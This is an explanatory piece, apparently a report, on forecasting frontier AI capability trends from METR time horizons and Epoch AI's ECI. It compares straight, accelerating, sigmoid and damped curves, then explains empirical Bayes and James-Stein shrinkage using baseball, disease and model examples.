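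Epoch AI backtested the curves with an expanding window. It fitted each curve to a small training set, ending in January 2024 for METR's horizons and June 2024 for the ECI, and predicted all the later scores. It then added one observation to the training set and repeated the process until the data ran out. It recorded the root mean square error (the square root of the average squared miss) for the next point and for all points within three, six, nine and twelve months. Before comparing the curves, it chose the six-month error as the main test, as a compromise between forecasting far enough ahead to be useful and having only a short span of data.

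Fitting separate trends to reasoning and non-reasoning models did best across the ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index. In these fits, reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning models gain 14 points a year on the ECI and non-reasoning models gain 6. A single straight line did best on WeirdML, which showed no sign of acceleration.

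To test how robust these rankings were, Epoch AI removed observations one at a time, or a tenth of the data at a time for daily series, and checked whether a different curve then ranked first. It counted a curve as close to the best if it ranked first in at least 5% of these trials. Several accelerating curves met this threshold on each of the three measures, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. The broad conclusions held for record-setting models, named releases and two kinds of daily series.

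The backtest probably overstates how well the winning candidate would have forecast at the time, because Epoch AI chose the candidates in April 2026, when it was well known that reasoning models had changed the pace. A forecaster in mid-2024 had no reason to draw a second line and, for some months after the first reasoning models appeared, would have had too few points to fit one. None of the five smooth curves can bend downward either, so the test could show that growth had sped up but had little chance of detecting a gradual slowdown.

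WeirdML's trend may be straight because companies have not aimed their recent training at problems that allow so few attempts and no tools, so progress there has been steadier. The benchmark also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change in the trend would be hard to detect. The three measures that sped up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and companies can train on the results. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks where this isn't possible. Forecasters should therefore be cautious about applying an acceleration measured on coding to legal or managerial work.

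### The case for a trend that keeps speeding up

On a superexponential trend, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first takes 131 days and each later one is 10% shorter than the last. After one year there have been 3.1 doublings, compared with 2.8 if every doubling took 131 days, and this gap is smaller than the noise in a typical measurement. After three years there have been 17, compared with 8. Infinitely many doublings take only 131/(1 − 0.9) = 1,310 days in total, so the horizon becomes infinite in about 3.6 years.

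The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, originally gave superexponential and exponential growth equal weight in its timelines forecast. It argues for superexponential growth mainly on conceptual grounds. People who can plan, investigate and correct their own mistakes can keep making progress on a project of almost any length, so an AI that acquires these general skills should find each further doubling of its time horizon easier. METR writes in *Time horizon limitations* (2026) that there is a good argument that an AI with fully general abilities would have an infinite horizon, so growth must eventually become superexponential. But METR adds that the AI Futures model is highly sensitive to exactly how quickly the doubling time shrinks, and that there is little data on this.

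Hilton thinks it unreasonable to put more than about 5% weight on a superexponential curve fitted to METR's measurements. He expects the trend to speed up eventually, when AI accelerates AI research, but argues that the measurements provide almost no evidence about when. When he wrote, the steep recent stretch consisted of reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its successes. Companies had only begun to spend heavily on this training, so they could increase that spending very quickly from a low base. Once they spend as much on it as on older methods, the spending can grow only as fast as their overall budgets. Another new method could bring another burst of progress, but the shape of the present burst is not evidence of how often such methods appear.

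He also gives a theoretical reason to expect a straight line. A model working on tasks twice as long gets feedback half as often, so training it should take about twice as much computing power. If computing power grows exponentially, horizons should too. He uses chess to counter the argument from general skills. Similar reasoning would predict that once chess programs have mastered tactics, improving from a rating of 3400 to 3500 is easier than improving from 2400 to 2500, but he says this has not been the case.

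An AI Futures forecaster replied that they mostly agreed about the data, but that it had never been the main basis for the forecast. They rejected the chess comparison, arguing that a rating of 3400 is far beyond any human, whereas a person who could complete a million-year project would need almost no new skill to complete a ten-million-year one. Hilton answered that reliability still falls as tasks get longer. A system that succeeds on 99% of million-year tasks would complete ten in a row only about 90% of the time, and a typical ten-million-year task is surely harder than ten separate million-year tasks. The forecaster called this the main argument against the time horizon becoming infinite at a finite date, but still found it strange that an AI near the limits of intelligence would almost always fail once tasks reached a certain length.

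The ECI result supports Hilton's point about forecasting. A quadratic curve fitted to the same eleven record scores up to August 2025 extends the acceleration that began with reasoning models and predicts 183 for August 2026. The actual score was 162.5, about 20 points lower than that prediction and within about two points of both straight lines.

Hilton's expectation of a slowdown has been less accurate so far. *METR Time Horizons* also predicted a return to a slower pace, in 2026 or 2027, as reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing. METR instead found faster progress at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. That finding fits Hilton's view that AI would eventually speed up AI research, but a forecaster who had counted on the slowdown would have predicted too little progress.

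Progress in mathematics has also made Hilton less sure of his argument. In a later note he observes that AI seems to have progressed to harder mathematics faster than an exponential trend in human working time would imply. A year earlier he had expected the same progress to take at least a couple of years. If a careful study confirmed this impression, he would take it as substantial evidence against his argument, which assumes that tasks with sparse feedback for an AI are also the ones that take people a long time. Such a study would be difficult because companies announce the open problems their models solve but seldom the ones they fail to solve, and because the result would depend on which mathematicians supplied the human times. Epoch AI's mathematics scores have not accelerated over the same months, though Hilton doubts that they would have to if his impression were right.

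### The case for a curve that levels off

Curves that flatten fit METR's results about as well as curves that steepen. In a Bayesian version of METR's model, fitted to the second suite up to GPT-5.2, four paths of ability over time score nearly the same for predictive accuracy: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a curve that approaches a ceiling. Adding the older models back to 2019 narrows the differences further. The forecasts still diverge widely. The curve with a ceiling almost never reaches a horizon of one month, while the straight line reaches a horizon of 125 years, less than two years after an equal mixture of the two accelerating curves does. The choice of path therefore depends mostly on what the forecaster believed before looking at the data.

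Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that growth in AI capabilities is levelling off. They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to the horizons of METR's 15 record-setting models up to November 2025. A sigmoid starts out nearly exponential, grows fastest at its inflection point and then flattens toward a ceiling. Their fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, already in the past, whereas METR's own sigmoid fit had put it far in the future. Their curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, so it typically missed by about 5 minutes and the exponential by about 18.

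The comparison gives the sigmoid an advantage, as the paper acknowledges. METR fitted its exponential to minimise errors in the logarithm of the horizon, while the sigmoid was fitted to minimise errors in the horizon itself, which is also how the two curves are compared. That measure depends almost entirely on the latest models: a 10% miss on GPT-5's 138 minutes counts more than six times as much as missing GPT-4's five-minute horizon completely. The sigmoid also has three adjustable parameters to the exponential's two, and both curves' errors were measured on the data used to fit them, not in a backtest.

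A sigmoid's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. On METR's old suite, o3 scored about 110 minutes in April 2025 and GPT-5 scored 138 minutes in August, so a curve with its inflection in June implies a ceiling of roughly four hours. Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the fit and scored 4 hours 49 minutes on the same suite, but its interval reached well below four hours. The intervals of the stronger models that followed also reach well below the ceiling when it is converted to the new suite. The ECI gives clearer evidence against this ceiling, which is less than one doubling above GPT-5's 138 minutes. The best ECI score rose by 17 points between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or more than three doublings on Epoch AI's rough conversion.

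Ge and colleagues also propose a richer model, in which capability is the product of a base component and a reasoning component:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Each component follows its own sigmoid, and the reasoning term is zero for models that don't reason. In the fitted model, the base component passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the reasoning component was projected to pass its own on 6 June 2026. A product of evenly spaced sigmoids provably grows exponentially at first, then more and more slowly as the components mature one by one, and stops growing when the last one matures. A long record of exponential growth could therefore come from a series of separate advances, in which case it would continue only as long as new ones arrived.

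This model's forecasts stay close to METR's line until about July 2026 and flatten after that. Results from the first months count against the forecast. Claude Fable 5.2's ECI of 174 in November was well above the earlier line, and METR's update that month showed horizons still growing. The hypothesis is harder to refute than the forecast, because it holds that another breakthrough would restart growth but includes no estimate of how likely one is. A forecaster can still use it as a reason to give a plateau some probability, as long as that probability falls as results like these come in.

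### Damping the slope

A forecaster who thinks the recent pace may fade, but can't say when, can damp the trend. Everette Gardner and Ed McKenzie developed the method in *Forecasting trends in time series* (1985). If L is the current level of the series, b its slope per period and φ a damping factor between 0 and 1, the forecast n periods ahead is

L + b(φ + φ² + … + φⁿ)

The forecast adds φ times the old slope b in the first period, φ² times in the second, and so on. With φ = 1 the formula gives a straight line, and with φ = 0 it predicts no change. For values in between, the forecast approaches a ceiling of L + bφ/(1 − φ). In the full method, the forecaster updates L and b after each new observation, giving recent data more weight, and chooses φ by minimising past forecast errors.

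Suppose the ECI is rising by 15 points a year, or 3.75 a quarter. With a factor of 0.9 a quarter, the next four quarters add 3.75 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656) = 11.6 points. The table gives the gains for other factors.

| Damping factor per quarter | Gain after one year | Gain after two years | Total gain, however long the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no damping) | 15.0 | 30.0 | no limit |
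| 0.95 | 13.2 | 24.0 | 71 |
| 0.9 | 11.6 | 19.2 | 34 |
| 0.8 | 8.9 | 12.5 | 15 |

A damping factor applies to a specific period, so switching from quarters to years without converting the factor changes the forecast. A factor of 0.9 a year, for example, would leave 13.5 of the 15 points in the first year. For time horizons, the factor applies to the number of doublings. Damping the 89-day doubling trend by 0.9 a quarter reduces the annual rise from 17-fold to ninefold, about what an undamped doubling time of 115 days would give.

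Whether damping improved the forecast in the ECI example depended on the date. Starting from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025, the damped forecast for a year later is 161.6 and the undamped one is 165. The best score on that date was 162.5, closer to the damped forecast. Less than four weeks later, GPT-6 Astra scored 167. By then the damped forecast had reached 162.3 and the undamped one 166.1, so the undamped forecast was much more accurate. Epoch AI re-estimated the index several times over these months, and Astra's score also appears as 166, but the undamped forecast is closer to either figure.

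Damping is well regarded because of its results in forecasting competitions, where organisers give every method the same past data and score its forecasts against values it hasn't seen. In the M3 competition (3,003 series) and the later M4 (100,000), damped smoothing was more accurate on average than the same method without damping. Theta, the method that won M3, also extends only part of the trend. Damping helps because an estimated slope contains noise and because growth in sales or output often slows. But most competition series come from business, economics and demography, and many have almost no trend.

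### When holding back the trend pays

In *Trend strength predicts when generative foundation models win*, Cherif (2026) measured how much of a known trend different forecasting methods continue. He generated artificial series that combined a trend with a fixed seasonal pattern and random noise, used each method to forecast 24 steps ahead, and divided the slope of the forecast by the true slope. A ratio of 1 means the method continued the full trend, and 0 means it predicted a flat line.

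He was mainly interested in Chronos, a neural network that has learned from a large collection of time series and forecasts new ones without being fitted to them. Its forecasts continued 0.80 of a linear slope and only 0.36 of an exponential one. The corresponding figures were 1.02 and 0.98 for conventional exponential smoothing with an undamped trend, and 0.66 and 0.67 for Theta. Chronos had no explicit instruction to damp trends, but it learned in training to continue them at less than their full slope. On a series rising by 15 points a year, 0.80 of the slope is 12 points, close to the result of damping by 0.9 a quarter.

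Cherif then compared the methods on 36 real series and split them by trend strength, the share of the variation (after removing the seasonal pattern) that a smooth trend explains. He measured errors relative to a simple seasonal forecast. On the weaker half, Chronos had an average error of 0.98, against 1.67 for exponential smoothing. On the stronger half, the averages were 1.39 and 1.64, a difference that could be due to chance. Chronos beat the classical methods on 78% of the weakly trending series and 44% of the strongly trending ones. Cherif used only small versions of Chronos, so larger ones might do better, although he expects the pattern to remain.

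Frontier AI scores follow a strong trend. A straight line explains about 98% of the variation in ECI scores among the thirteen record-setting reasoning models in Epoch AI's data. Choosing only record scores inflates that figure, but even a much lower one would put these scores in the half of Cherif's series with stronger trends, where reducing the slope did not reliably improve forecasts. A forecaster who does use a pretrained network should give it the logarithm of time horizons, because the trend in raw hours is exponential and Chronos would cut the slope by nearly two-thirds.

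AI benchmarks also provide evidence for damping, but on a different issue. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) kept the AI models fixed while the test questions got newer. They tested 19 open models on 12 sets of dated questions, drawn from sources such as patents, court decisions and medical papers, and predicted each model's accuracy on the next year's or month's questions from its accuracy on earlier ones. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

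| Method | Next year | Next month |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all past scores | 3.08 | 2.16 |
| Straight line | 2.76 | 1.53 |
| Damped trend | 2.36 | 1.39 |
| Last score, unchanged | 2.00 | 1.74 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.94 | 1.34 |

Damping improved on the straight line by 14% for annual forecasts and 9% for monthly ones, but for annual forecasts, repeating the last score was better than either. Errors were much larger on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark analysed separately. The damped trend did slightly worse there than the straight line, with an error of 8.7 points against 8.5, and repeating the last score was again marginally better than both.

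These series need not rise, because a fixed model's accuracy can drift in either direction as the world and the questions change. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, for example, did better on newer news questions and worse on newer scientific citations. The best frontier score rises because companies release better models, and repeating the last score would have missed the August 2026 ECI by 12.5 points. The results of Thomas and colleagues can help someone judge how a deployed model will perform on next year's documents, but for frontier forecasts they support only the general point that damping helps when slopes are unreliable.

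Forecasters of the frontier therefore have little statistical reason to damp the trend heavily over the next few quarters. They have better reason to damp it if spending on training or the gains from reinforcement learning seem likely to slow. In that case, a damping factor near 0.95 a quarter lowers the forecast by less than two ECI points over one year and by six over two. The damped trend can also serve as one of several scenarios, alongside a straight line and a faster trend.

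### How far the line can go

Regression software supplies an error range for a forecast, but the range depends on the line continuing. For a straight line through n points, the standard error of a new score at date t is

s × √(1 + 1/n + (t − t̄)²/Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

where s is the typical scatter around the line, tᵢ are the release dates of the models and t̄ is their average. The last term makes the range widen as the forecast moves away from the data. For Epoch AI's thirteen reasoning models, s is about 1.2 points, which puts a 95% interval from 165 to 171 around the line's 168 for early November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2's 174 fell outside it, only five months after the last model in the fit. GPT-6 Astra's 167 in September had fallen inside its own interval.

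The formula for the range accounts for scatter and for uncertainty about a constant slope, but not for a change in slope. It also understates the scatter, because the series contains only record scores. It is safer to base the range on errors from a backtest, which include times when the trend changed. But Epoch AI's main backtest covered forecasts only six months ahead, and the data contain few separate periods of a year or more, so even these errors are weak evidence about long forecasts.

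METR's three doubling times give a rough idea of how far ahead a forecast can rely on a single trend line. Six months after Opus 4.5, the fastest and slowest lines are 1.1 doublings apart, while the 95% interval around a typical horizon measurement spans about two, so the choice of window matters less than the measurement noise. The gap between the lines grows to 2.2 doublings after a year and to 4.5 after two years, which is far more than the noise in any one measurement.

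For forecasts of about a year or more, it makes sense to assign probabilities to several slopes. Suppose a forecaster in November 2025 had given the 131-day doubling time a probability of 50% and the 89-day and 196-day doubling times 25% each. The average is 2.9 doublings over the following year, an increase from 4.9 hours to about 36. Differences among the slopes contribute a standard deviation of 0.8 doublings and measurement noise contributes 0.5, for a combined 0.94. This gives an 80% interval of roughly 16 to 84 hours if the errors are close to normal. Most of the interval's width comes from uncertainty about the slope, which a better measurement of Opus 4.5 would not reduce.

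## Calculating a shrunken estimate for a model off the trend

A shrunken estimate of a new model's capability is a weighted average of the model's score and the trend line's estimate. The reason for using one goes back to Francis Galton's research on human height in the 1880s. His paper *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* compared adults with their parents. The children of tall parents tended to be taller than average but shorter than their parents, and the children of short parents tended to be shorter than average but taller than their parents. In his chart *Rate of Regression in Hereditary Stature*, the children's heights differ from the average by two-thirds as much as their parents' heights do, so if the parents' combined height is three inches above average, their children will be about two inches above it.

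Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It appears whenever two quantities are related but not perfectly, so nothing has to push the heights back toward the average. It also works in reverse, since unusually tall children tend to have parents shorter than they are. Similarly, the AI model furthest above the line on one set of tasks will usually land closer to it on a fresh set, even though the model has not changed, because luck contributed to its first score and is unlikely to help as much again. Stigler (1990) traces the same reasoning to the psychologist Truman Kelley, who in 1923 estimated pupils' true ability by moving their test scores toward the average.

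### The formula

Suppose the trend line predicts a score of m for a model's release date and the model scores y. The residual has two parts:

y − m = d + e

Here d is the true departure of the model's capability from the trend line, and e is measurement error. Across many frontier models, d averages zero with a standard deviation of τ, the spread about the trend. The error e also averages zero, with a standard deviation of σ, the measurement noise. If d and e are uncorrelated, the variance of the residual is τ² + σ².

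The forecaster sees only the sum of d and e and wants to know d. The best estimate proportional to the residual multiplies it by the slope that a regression of d on the residual would have, which is their covariance divided by the variance of the residual. The covariance is just τ², because the error has nothing to do with d. This gives the retained share k and the shrunken estimate:

k = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

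estimate = m + k(y − m)

When τ equals σ, the two sources contribute equally to a typical residual, and the estimate keeps half of it. The estimate keeps a fifth if σ is twice τ and four-fifths if τ is twice σ. Galton's two-thirds corresponds to τ² = 2σ².

The shrunken estimate has an error variance of kσ², which is smaller than both σ² and τ² because the estimate uses both the measurement and the trend. If d and e are normally distributed, the true capability is also normally distributed around the shrunken estimate, with this variance. *Parametric Empirical Bayes Inference* (Morris, 1983) gives the same results for the general case of shrinking toward a regression line.

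### Claude Opus 4.6 as an example

METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 is 12 hours. The interval of five to 66 hours described earlier gives a σ of log₂(66/5)/3.92, or 0.95 doublings. The slightly narrower interval in METR's later data gives 0.90, which barely changes the results. The trend line passes through GPT-5's 214 minutes and doubles every 131 days. It had reached 9.3 hours when Opus 4.6 came out, six months after GPT-5. Rounding this down to nine hours allows for METR's March correction.

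The residual is log₂(12/9), or 0.42 doublings. With a τ of half a doubling, k is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.90), or 0.22. The estimate keeps 0.09 doublings of the residual, so the estimated horizon is 9 × 2^0.09 = 9.6 hours. The table shows how the result depends on τ.

| Spread about the trend (τ) | Retained share (k) | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 doublings | 0.06 | 9.2 h | 6.6–12.7 h |
| 0.5 doublings | 0.22 | 9.6 h | 5.2–17.5 h |
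| 1 doubling | 0.53 | 10.5 h | 4.1–27 h |
| 2 doublings | 0.82 | 11.4 h | 3.5–36 h |

All four estimates lie between 9 and 12 hours, so for this model the choice of τ affects the range far more than the estimate. A τ of half a doubling means about two-thirds of frontier models have true horizons within a factor of 1.4 of the line. A τ of two doublings widens that to a factor of four, which makes the line almost useless as a guide to any one model.

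The choice of line matters more here than doubling τ from 0.5 to 1. A line drawn through Opus 4.5 at the same 131-day pace reaches only 7.2 hours on the release date of Opus 4.6, and the middle two estimates fall to 8.0 and 9.4 hours. A line drawn through a single model carries that model's measurement error, which the basic formula ignores. A forecaster can add the variance of the line's prediction to τ², so that a less certain line pulls the estimate less. For the line through GPT-5, the error is about half a doubling. Including it when τ is 0.5 raises k from 0.22 to 0.36 and the estimate from 9.6 to 10 hours.

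The formula also assumes symmetric error, but Opus 4.6's interval extends further above its score than below it. If we use a σ of 0.64 doublings below the score and 1.25 above it, and average over the plausible horizons on the logarithmic scale, the estimate is about 10.2 hours for a τ of 0.5 and 12.1 hours for a τ of 1. When τ is 1, the long upper tail offsets all of the shrinkage toward the trend line.

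These calculations account only for random error. METR's checks suggest that noise in the task lengths biases Opus 4.6's horizon upward, and a forecaster who accepts this should correct the 12-hour estimate before shrinking it. Otherwise, part of the bias will remain in the shrunken estimate.

### Estimating the spread about the trend

Nobody observes τ directly, because every residual mixes true departures with noise. But the variance of the residuals estimates τ² + σ², so subtracting the noise variance leaves an estimate of τ²:

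τ² ≈ (sum of squared residuals)/(n − 2) − σ²

Here n is the number of models, and the 2 allows for the slope and height of a fitted straight line. If the result is negative, Morris sets it to zero.

This can work badly, as it does for the six models in the earlier table of METR's intervals. A straight line through the logarithms of their horizons leaves a residual variance of 0.09, but the published intervals imply an average noise variance of 0.34. The difference is negative, so the estimate of τ is zero and the formula would move every model all the way to the line.

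Frontier models are unlikely to be that uniform. The published intervals overstate the noise to subtract because they include error that the six models share, which doesn't add to the residuals. The answer depends almost entirely on the noise figure, which nobody has measured well. The earlier estimate of 0.25 doublings for models tested on the same tasks gives a τ of 0.17, but 0.25 is probably too low for Opus 4.6.

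A longer series would improve the estimate of τ only slowly. Suppose τ and σ are both half a doubling, so the correct retained share is 0.5, and a forecaster fits a line to 12 models. The estimate of τ will be zero by chance about 11% of the time. The middle 95% of estimates run from zero to 0.88 doublings, which correspond to retained shares from zero to 0.76. With 20 models, the highest retained share in that range falls only to 0.71, and the estimate of τ is still zero 4% of the time.

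Small samples also bias the calculation toward too much shrinkage. The share removed, 1 − k, rises steeply as τ² approaches zero, so underestimating τ² raises that share more than overestimating τ² by the same amount lowers it. Morris corrects for this by multiplying the share removed by (n − 4)/(n − 2) when the target is a straight line. With 12 models the multiplier is 0.8, so the estimate keeps at least a fifth of any residual, even when the estimated τ is zero. With six models the multiplier is 0.5, so the estimate keeps at least half.

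A single value of τ from a short series is unreliable, so a forecaster can calculate the estimate for several plausible values, as in the table for Opus 4.6, or average the estimates, weighting each by the probability of its τ. If the model being estimated is the outlier, the forecaster should also leave it out of the series, because its extreme score pulls the fitted line toward itself and makes its residual look smaller.

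### Why shrinking several scores together works

Empirical Bayes uses the data to set both the target and the amount of shrinkage. The forecaster assumes only the general form of the distribution of true values and estimates its centre and spread from the whole group of scores. In an ordinary Bayesian analysis, the forecaster would specify the distribution before seeing the scores.

The best-known result on the subject doesn't need even that assumption. In 1961 Willard James and Charles Stein considered the problem of estimating three or more unknown quantities, each measured once. They assumed that the errors were independent and normal, with the same known variance, and judged the estimates by their total squared error. The obvious method is to use each measurement as it stands. James and Stein showed that a different rule has a lower expected total error whatever the true values are. With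 scores in units of σ, the rule is:

estimate = target + (1 − (n − 2)/S) × (score − target)

Each target can be any guess made in advance, and S is the sum of the squared distances between the n scores and their targets. The term (n − 2)/S estimates σ²/(τ² + σ²), so the factor multiplying the distance estimates k. If the targets are poor and the scores lie far from them, S is large and the rule hardly moves the scores.

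For ten quantities, the raw scores have an expected total squared error of 10. If the targets are exactly right, the rule cuts this to 2. If the true values are typically one σ from their targets, the expected error is at most 6.4, and if they are typically three σ away, it is at most 9.3. The rule helps very little when the targets are bad, but its expected error never exceeds 10.

Stigler explains the result with Galton's regression lines. On a chart with each model's measured score on the horizontal axis and its true capability on the vertical, taking scores at face value means reading capability off the 45-degree line. That line is right for predicting a score from a known capability, but the forecaster needs to predict capability from scores, and the line that does this with the smallest squared error is usually flatter. Nobody can draw the flatter line exactly, since the true capabilities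 are unknown. But measurement error adds a known amount to the spread of the scores, so the forecaster can use that spread to estimate how much flatter the line should be. With only one or two models, a straight line can pass through every point, leaving no error for a flatter line to remove.

The theorem's guarantee covers only total error across the group, so shrinkage can still make an individual estimate worse. Morris also points out that the guarantee fails if the error on any one quantity matters even twice as much as the average of the others, as it does for someone who cares mainly about the leading model. Estimating the target from the same data uses up information, which raises the minimum from three scores to four for a shared average and to five for a straight line. METR's scores also have unequal and partly shared errors, so the case for shrinking them depends on whether the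 assumptions about τ and σ are reasonable, which the theorem can't establish.

### What happened to the baseball players

Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, tested the rule on 18 professional baseball players. They used each player's batting average (the share of official attempts that produced a hit) over his first 45 attempts of the 1970 season to predict his average for the rest of the season. They converted the averages to a scale that made the noise about equal for every player, and on that scale the rule kept 21% of each player's distance from the group average.

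On that scale, the raw averages had a total squared error of 17.56 and the shrunken ones 5.01. Shrinkage brought 15 of the 18 predictions closer to the later results. Thurman Munson's early average of .178 became .244, and he went on to hit .316. Roberto Clemente was one of the three players for whom shrinkage did worse. Efron and Morris had included him as a test because he was known to be exceptional. His .400 became .290, and he went on to hit .346, so both predictions missed by about the same amount.

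Morris later used a version closer to the frontier problem because it shrinks toward a curve over time. He wanted to know whether Ty Cobb, who hit above .400 in three of his 24 seasons, had ever had an underlying ability that high. He fitted a quadratic curve to the 24 averages and estimated a noise of about .022 and a true spread around the curve of .015. The estimate for a typical season kept 38% of the distance between that season's average and the curve. Cobb's best average, .420 in 1911, shrank to an estimate of .392, with a 34% chance that his true level that year was at least .400.

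No single season had more than a 50% chance of being a true .400. But Morris estimated about an 88% chance that at least one of them was, treating the seasons as independent. Similarly, a forecaster may reasonably doubt each of several frontier models' high scores and still believe that at least one of the models is well above the trend line.

### Noisier scores move further

The players had the same number of attempts, so their results were about equally noisy. Measurements of AI models differ much more in precision, so the formula needs a separate σ for each model. Suppose τ is half a doubling and two models each score one doubling above the line. If the first has a σ of 0.5, its shrunken estimate is half a doubling above the line. If the second is measured as poorly as Opus 4.6, its estimate is only 0.22 doublings above the line.

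Shrinkage can change the ranking of the models. Efron and Morris estimated how common toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, was in 36 cities in El Salvador, compared with the rate predicted from the ages of the people tested. The city with the highest measured rate was 29% above expectation, with a standard error of 30 percentage points. The second was 21% above, with a standard error of 4 points. After shrinkage, the first city was 3.5% above expectation and the second was 19% above. The first city had ranked highest mainly because its rate was measured so imprecisely.

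When the noise is unequal, the fitted line and τ depend on each other, because a model's weight in the fit should be 1/(τ² + σ²). Morris starts with a guess at τ², fits a weighted line, recalculates τ² from the residuals, and repeats until τ² stops changing, usually after four to eight rounds. This method loses the James-Stein guarantee. Morris thinks the loss is worth accepting, because versions of the rule that keep the guarantee under unequal noise have to shrink precise measurements more than imprecise ones, which he calls absurd.

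This method needs data from comparable cases. Morris notes that adding a pitcher, or the success rate of a new product, to the 18 baseball players would probably make the estimates worse for everyone. Mixing different kinds of AI model carries the same risk. OpenAI's o1 was far above the line for non-reasoning models, and pooling it with them would have moved its score toward a group it didn't belong to. It would also have raised the estimate of τ for the other models, leaving too much noise in their scores.

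Even with 36 cities, the estimate of τ² had a standard error of about a third of its value. Forecasters of frontier models usually have a third to half as many cases.

### METR's test of a common slope

METR has tested pooling on its own data, though it pooled the slopes of its success curves rather than the horizons. Its standard method estimates a separate slope, β, for each model. The alternative it tested uses one slope for all models and lets only the horizons differ.

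To compare the two, METR removed one model's attempts on one family of tasks, fitted the curve to everything else, and predicted how often the model would pass those tasks. It repeated this for every model and family. Leaving out whole families made the test harder, because results on nearly identical tasks could not help the prediction. The common slope did best on both of METR's measures, squared error and the likelihood of the observed passes and fails. METR also tried pulling each slope partway toward the average, and the predictions kept improving as the pull grew stronger, up to a full pull, which gives every model the common slope.

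The best k for slopes in the shrinkage formula appears to be close to zero. Models may differ somewhat in how quickly their success falls as tasks get longer, but METR's tasks measure those differences so poorly that ignoring them gives better predictions than estimating them.

METR's earlier mistake also involved pulling slopes, but its penalty pulled them toward zero. Zero is a bad guess for every model, because it would mean that the model is as likely to complete a 30-hour task as a one-minute task. The average slope is a sensible guess for a model whose own slope is uncertain. METR's penalty also had a fixed strength, so it flattened the curves however badly zero fitted them, whereas the James-Stein rule pulls less when the scores lie far from the target.

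Pooling the slopes changes Opus 4.6's horizon more than shrinking the horizon itself does. With the common slope, its estimate falls from 12 hours to about 8 hours 20 minutes, slightly below the nine-hour line used earlier. The estimate also becomes much less sensitive to errors in the task lengths. METR's correction for those errors cut the standard estimate by about a third, but it cuts the common-slope estimate by only 6%. Both corrected estimates are a little under eight hours, so the shape of the model's fitted curve may account for much of its apparent lead over the line. A forecaster who switches to the common slope should recalculate the other models' horizons with it too before measuring residuals, since the line will also move.

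The test doesn't show that moving horizons toward a trend line improves forecasts. Frontier models clearly differ in their horizons, and a line fitted against release date could be a worse target than an average slope. Checking whether it does improve forecasts would require a second, independent set of task scores for models that were well above or below the line on the first set.

### When shrinkage has little to correct

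Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, report a case in which shrinkage barely helped. They used GPT-5.1 with web search to estimate the probabilities of 1,587 events in ForecastBench, a collection of forecasting questions. For each event they also generated related questions, such as whether the event would fail to happen, a rival outcome would happen, or a result would pass a higher or lower threshold. They then applied the James-Stein rule to each cluster of about seven questions, moving every probability toward the cluster's average. They estimated the noise from ten separate runs of the forecaster on each question.

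They measured accuracy with the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

| Change to the original forecasts | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Shrinking toward the cluster average | −0.88% |
| The same, with separate noise for each question | −1.64% |
| Shrinking log-odds toward the cluster average | +2.31% |
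| Shrinking every probability toward zero | −1.21% |
| Averaging ten runs | −6.57% |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that shrinkage did not meaningfully improve the forecasts. Averaging ten runs did improve them, so there was noise to remove, and the problem was probably the average toward which the forecasts were shrunk. If an event has a 90% probability, its opposite has 10%, and any such pair averages 50%. Adding rival outcomes or further thresholds changes the average, so it depends on how the questions were written. The true probabilities within such a cluster are also far apart. If they have a spread of 0.4 and the runs vary by 0.05, the formula moves each forecast less than 2% of the way to the average.

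A trend line is a better target than these averages because successive frontier models do tend to lie near it. But the same arithmetic shrinks a precise measurement very little. If a model's σ is 0.25 doublings and the field's τ is one doubling, the shrunken estimate keeps 94% of the model's residual, so a forecaster can use the raw estimate without losing much accuracy.

Shrinkage also can't remove errors that the target and the score share. If ten runs of one forecaster all rely on the same misleading article, their agreement will make the noise look small. Similarly, moving a model's horizon toward the trend line doesn't correct any error that METR's tasks cause in all the scores.

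A second measurement on fresh tasks could expose that error and would also reduce the random noise. If it were as precise as the first and its errors were independent, averaging the two would cut Opus 4.6's σ from 0.95 to 0.67 doublings. With a τ of half a doubling, the retained share would rise from 0.22 to 0.36, and the forecaster would rely less on the trend line.

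## What shrinking costs when a model really is exceptional

Shrinkage lowers the average error across frontier models, but it underestimates the ones that truly are far above the trend. If σ and τ are both two points on an index, a shrunken estimate keeps half of every residual. A model whose true capability is four points above the trend line will score four points above it on average over repeated measurements, but its shrunken estimate will average only two points above. In general, the estimate for a model that is truly d above the line is too low by (1 − k)d on average.

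A forecaster can defend shrinkage with a different average, taken over all models with the same score. Models that scored four points above the line all get a shrunken estimate of two points above it. Some of them really are four or more points above the line, but more are one or two points above and scored higher by luck, because models near the line are more common. The group's true capabilities average two points above the line, as estimated.

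### Two kinds of unbiased estimate

Both sides are describing a kind of unbiasedness. Raw scores are unbiased in the sense that the estimates of any given model average out to its true capability, provided the benchmark itself isn't biased. Correctly shrunken estimates are unbiased in the sense that the true capabilities of all models with a given estimate average out to that estimate.

No estimate can have both properties when there is noise. If each model's estimates average out to its true value, each estimate is the truth plus an error, so the estimates vary more across models than the true values do. If the true values of models with the same estimate average out to that estimate, each true value is the estimate plus whatever the forecaster still doesn't know, so the estimates vary less than the true values, which contradicts the first result. In the example, the standard deviation is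 2.8 points for raw residuals, 2.0 for true departures and 1.4 for shrunken residuals.

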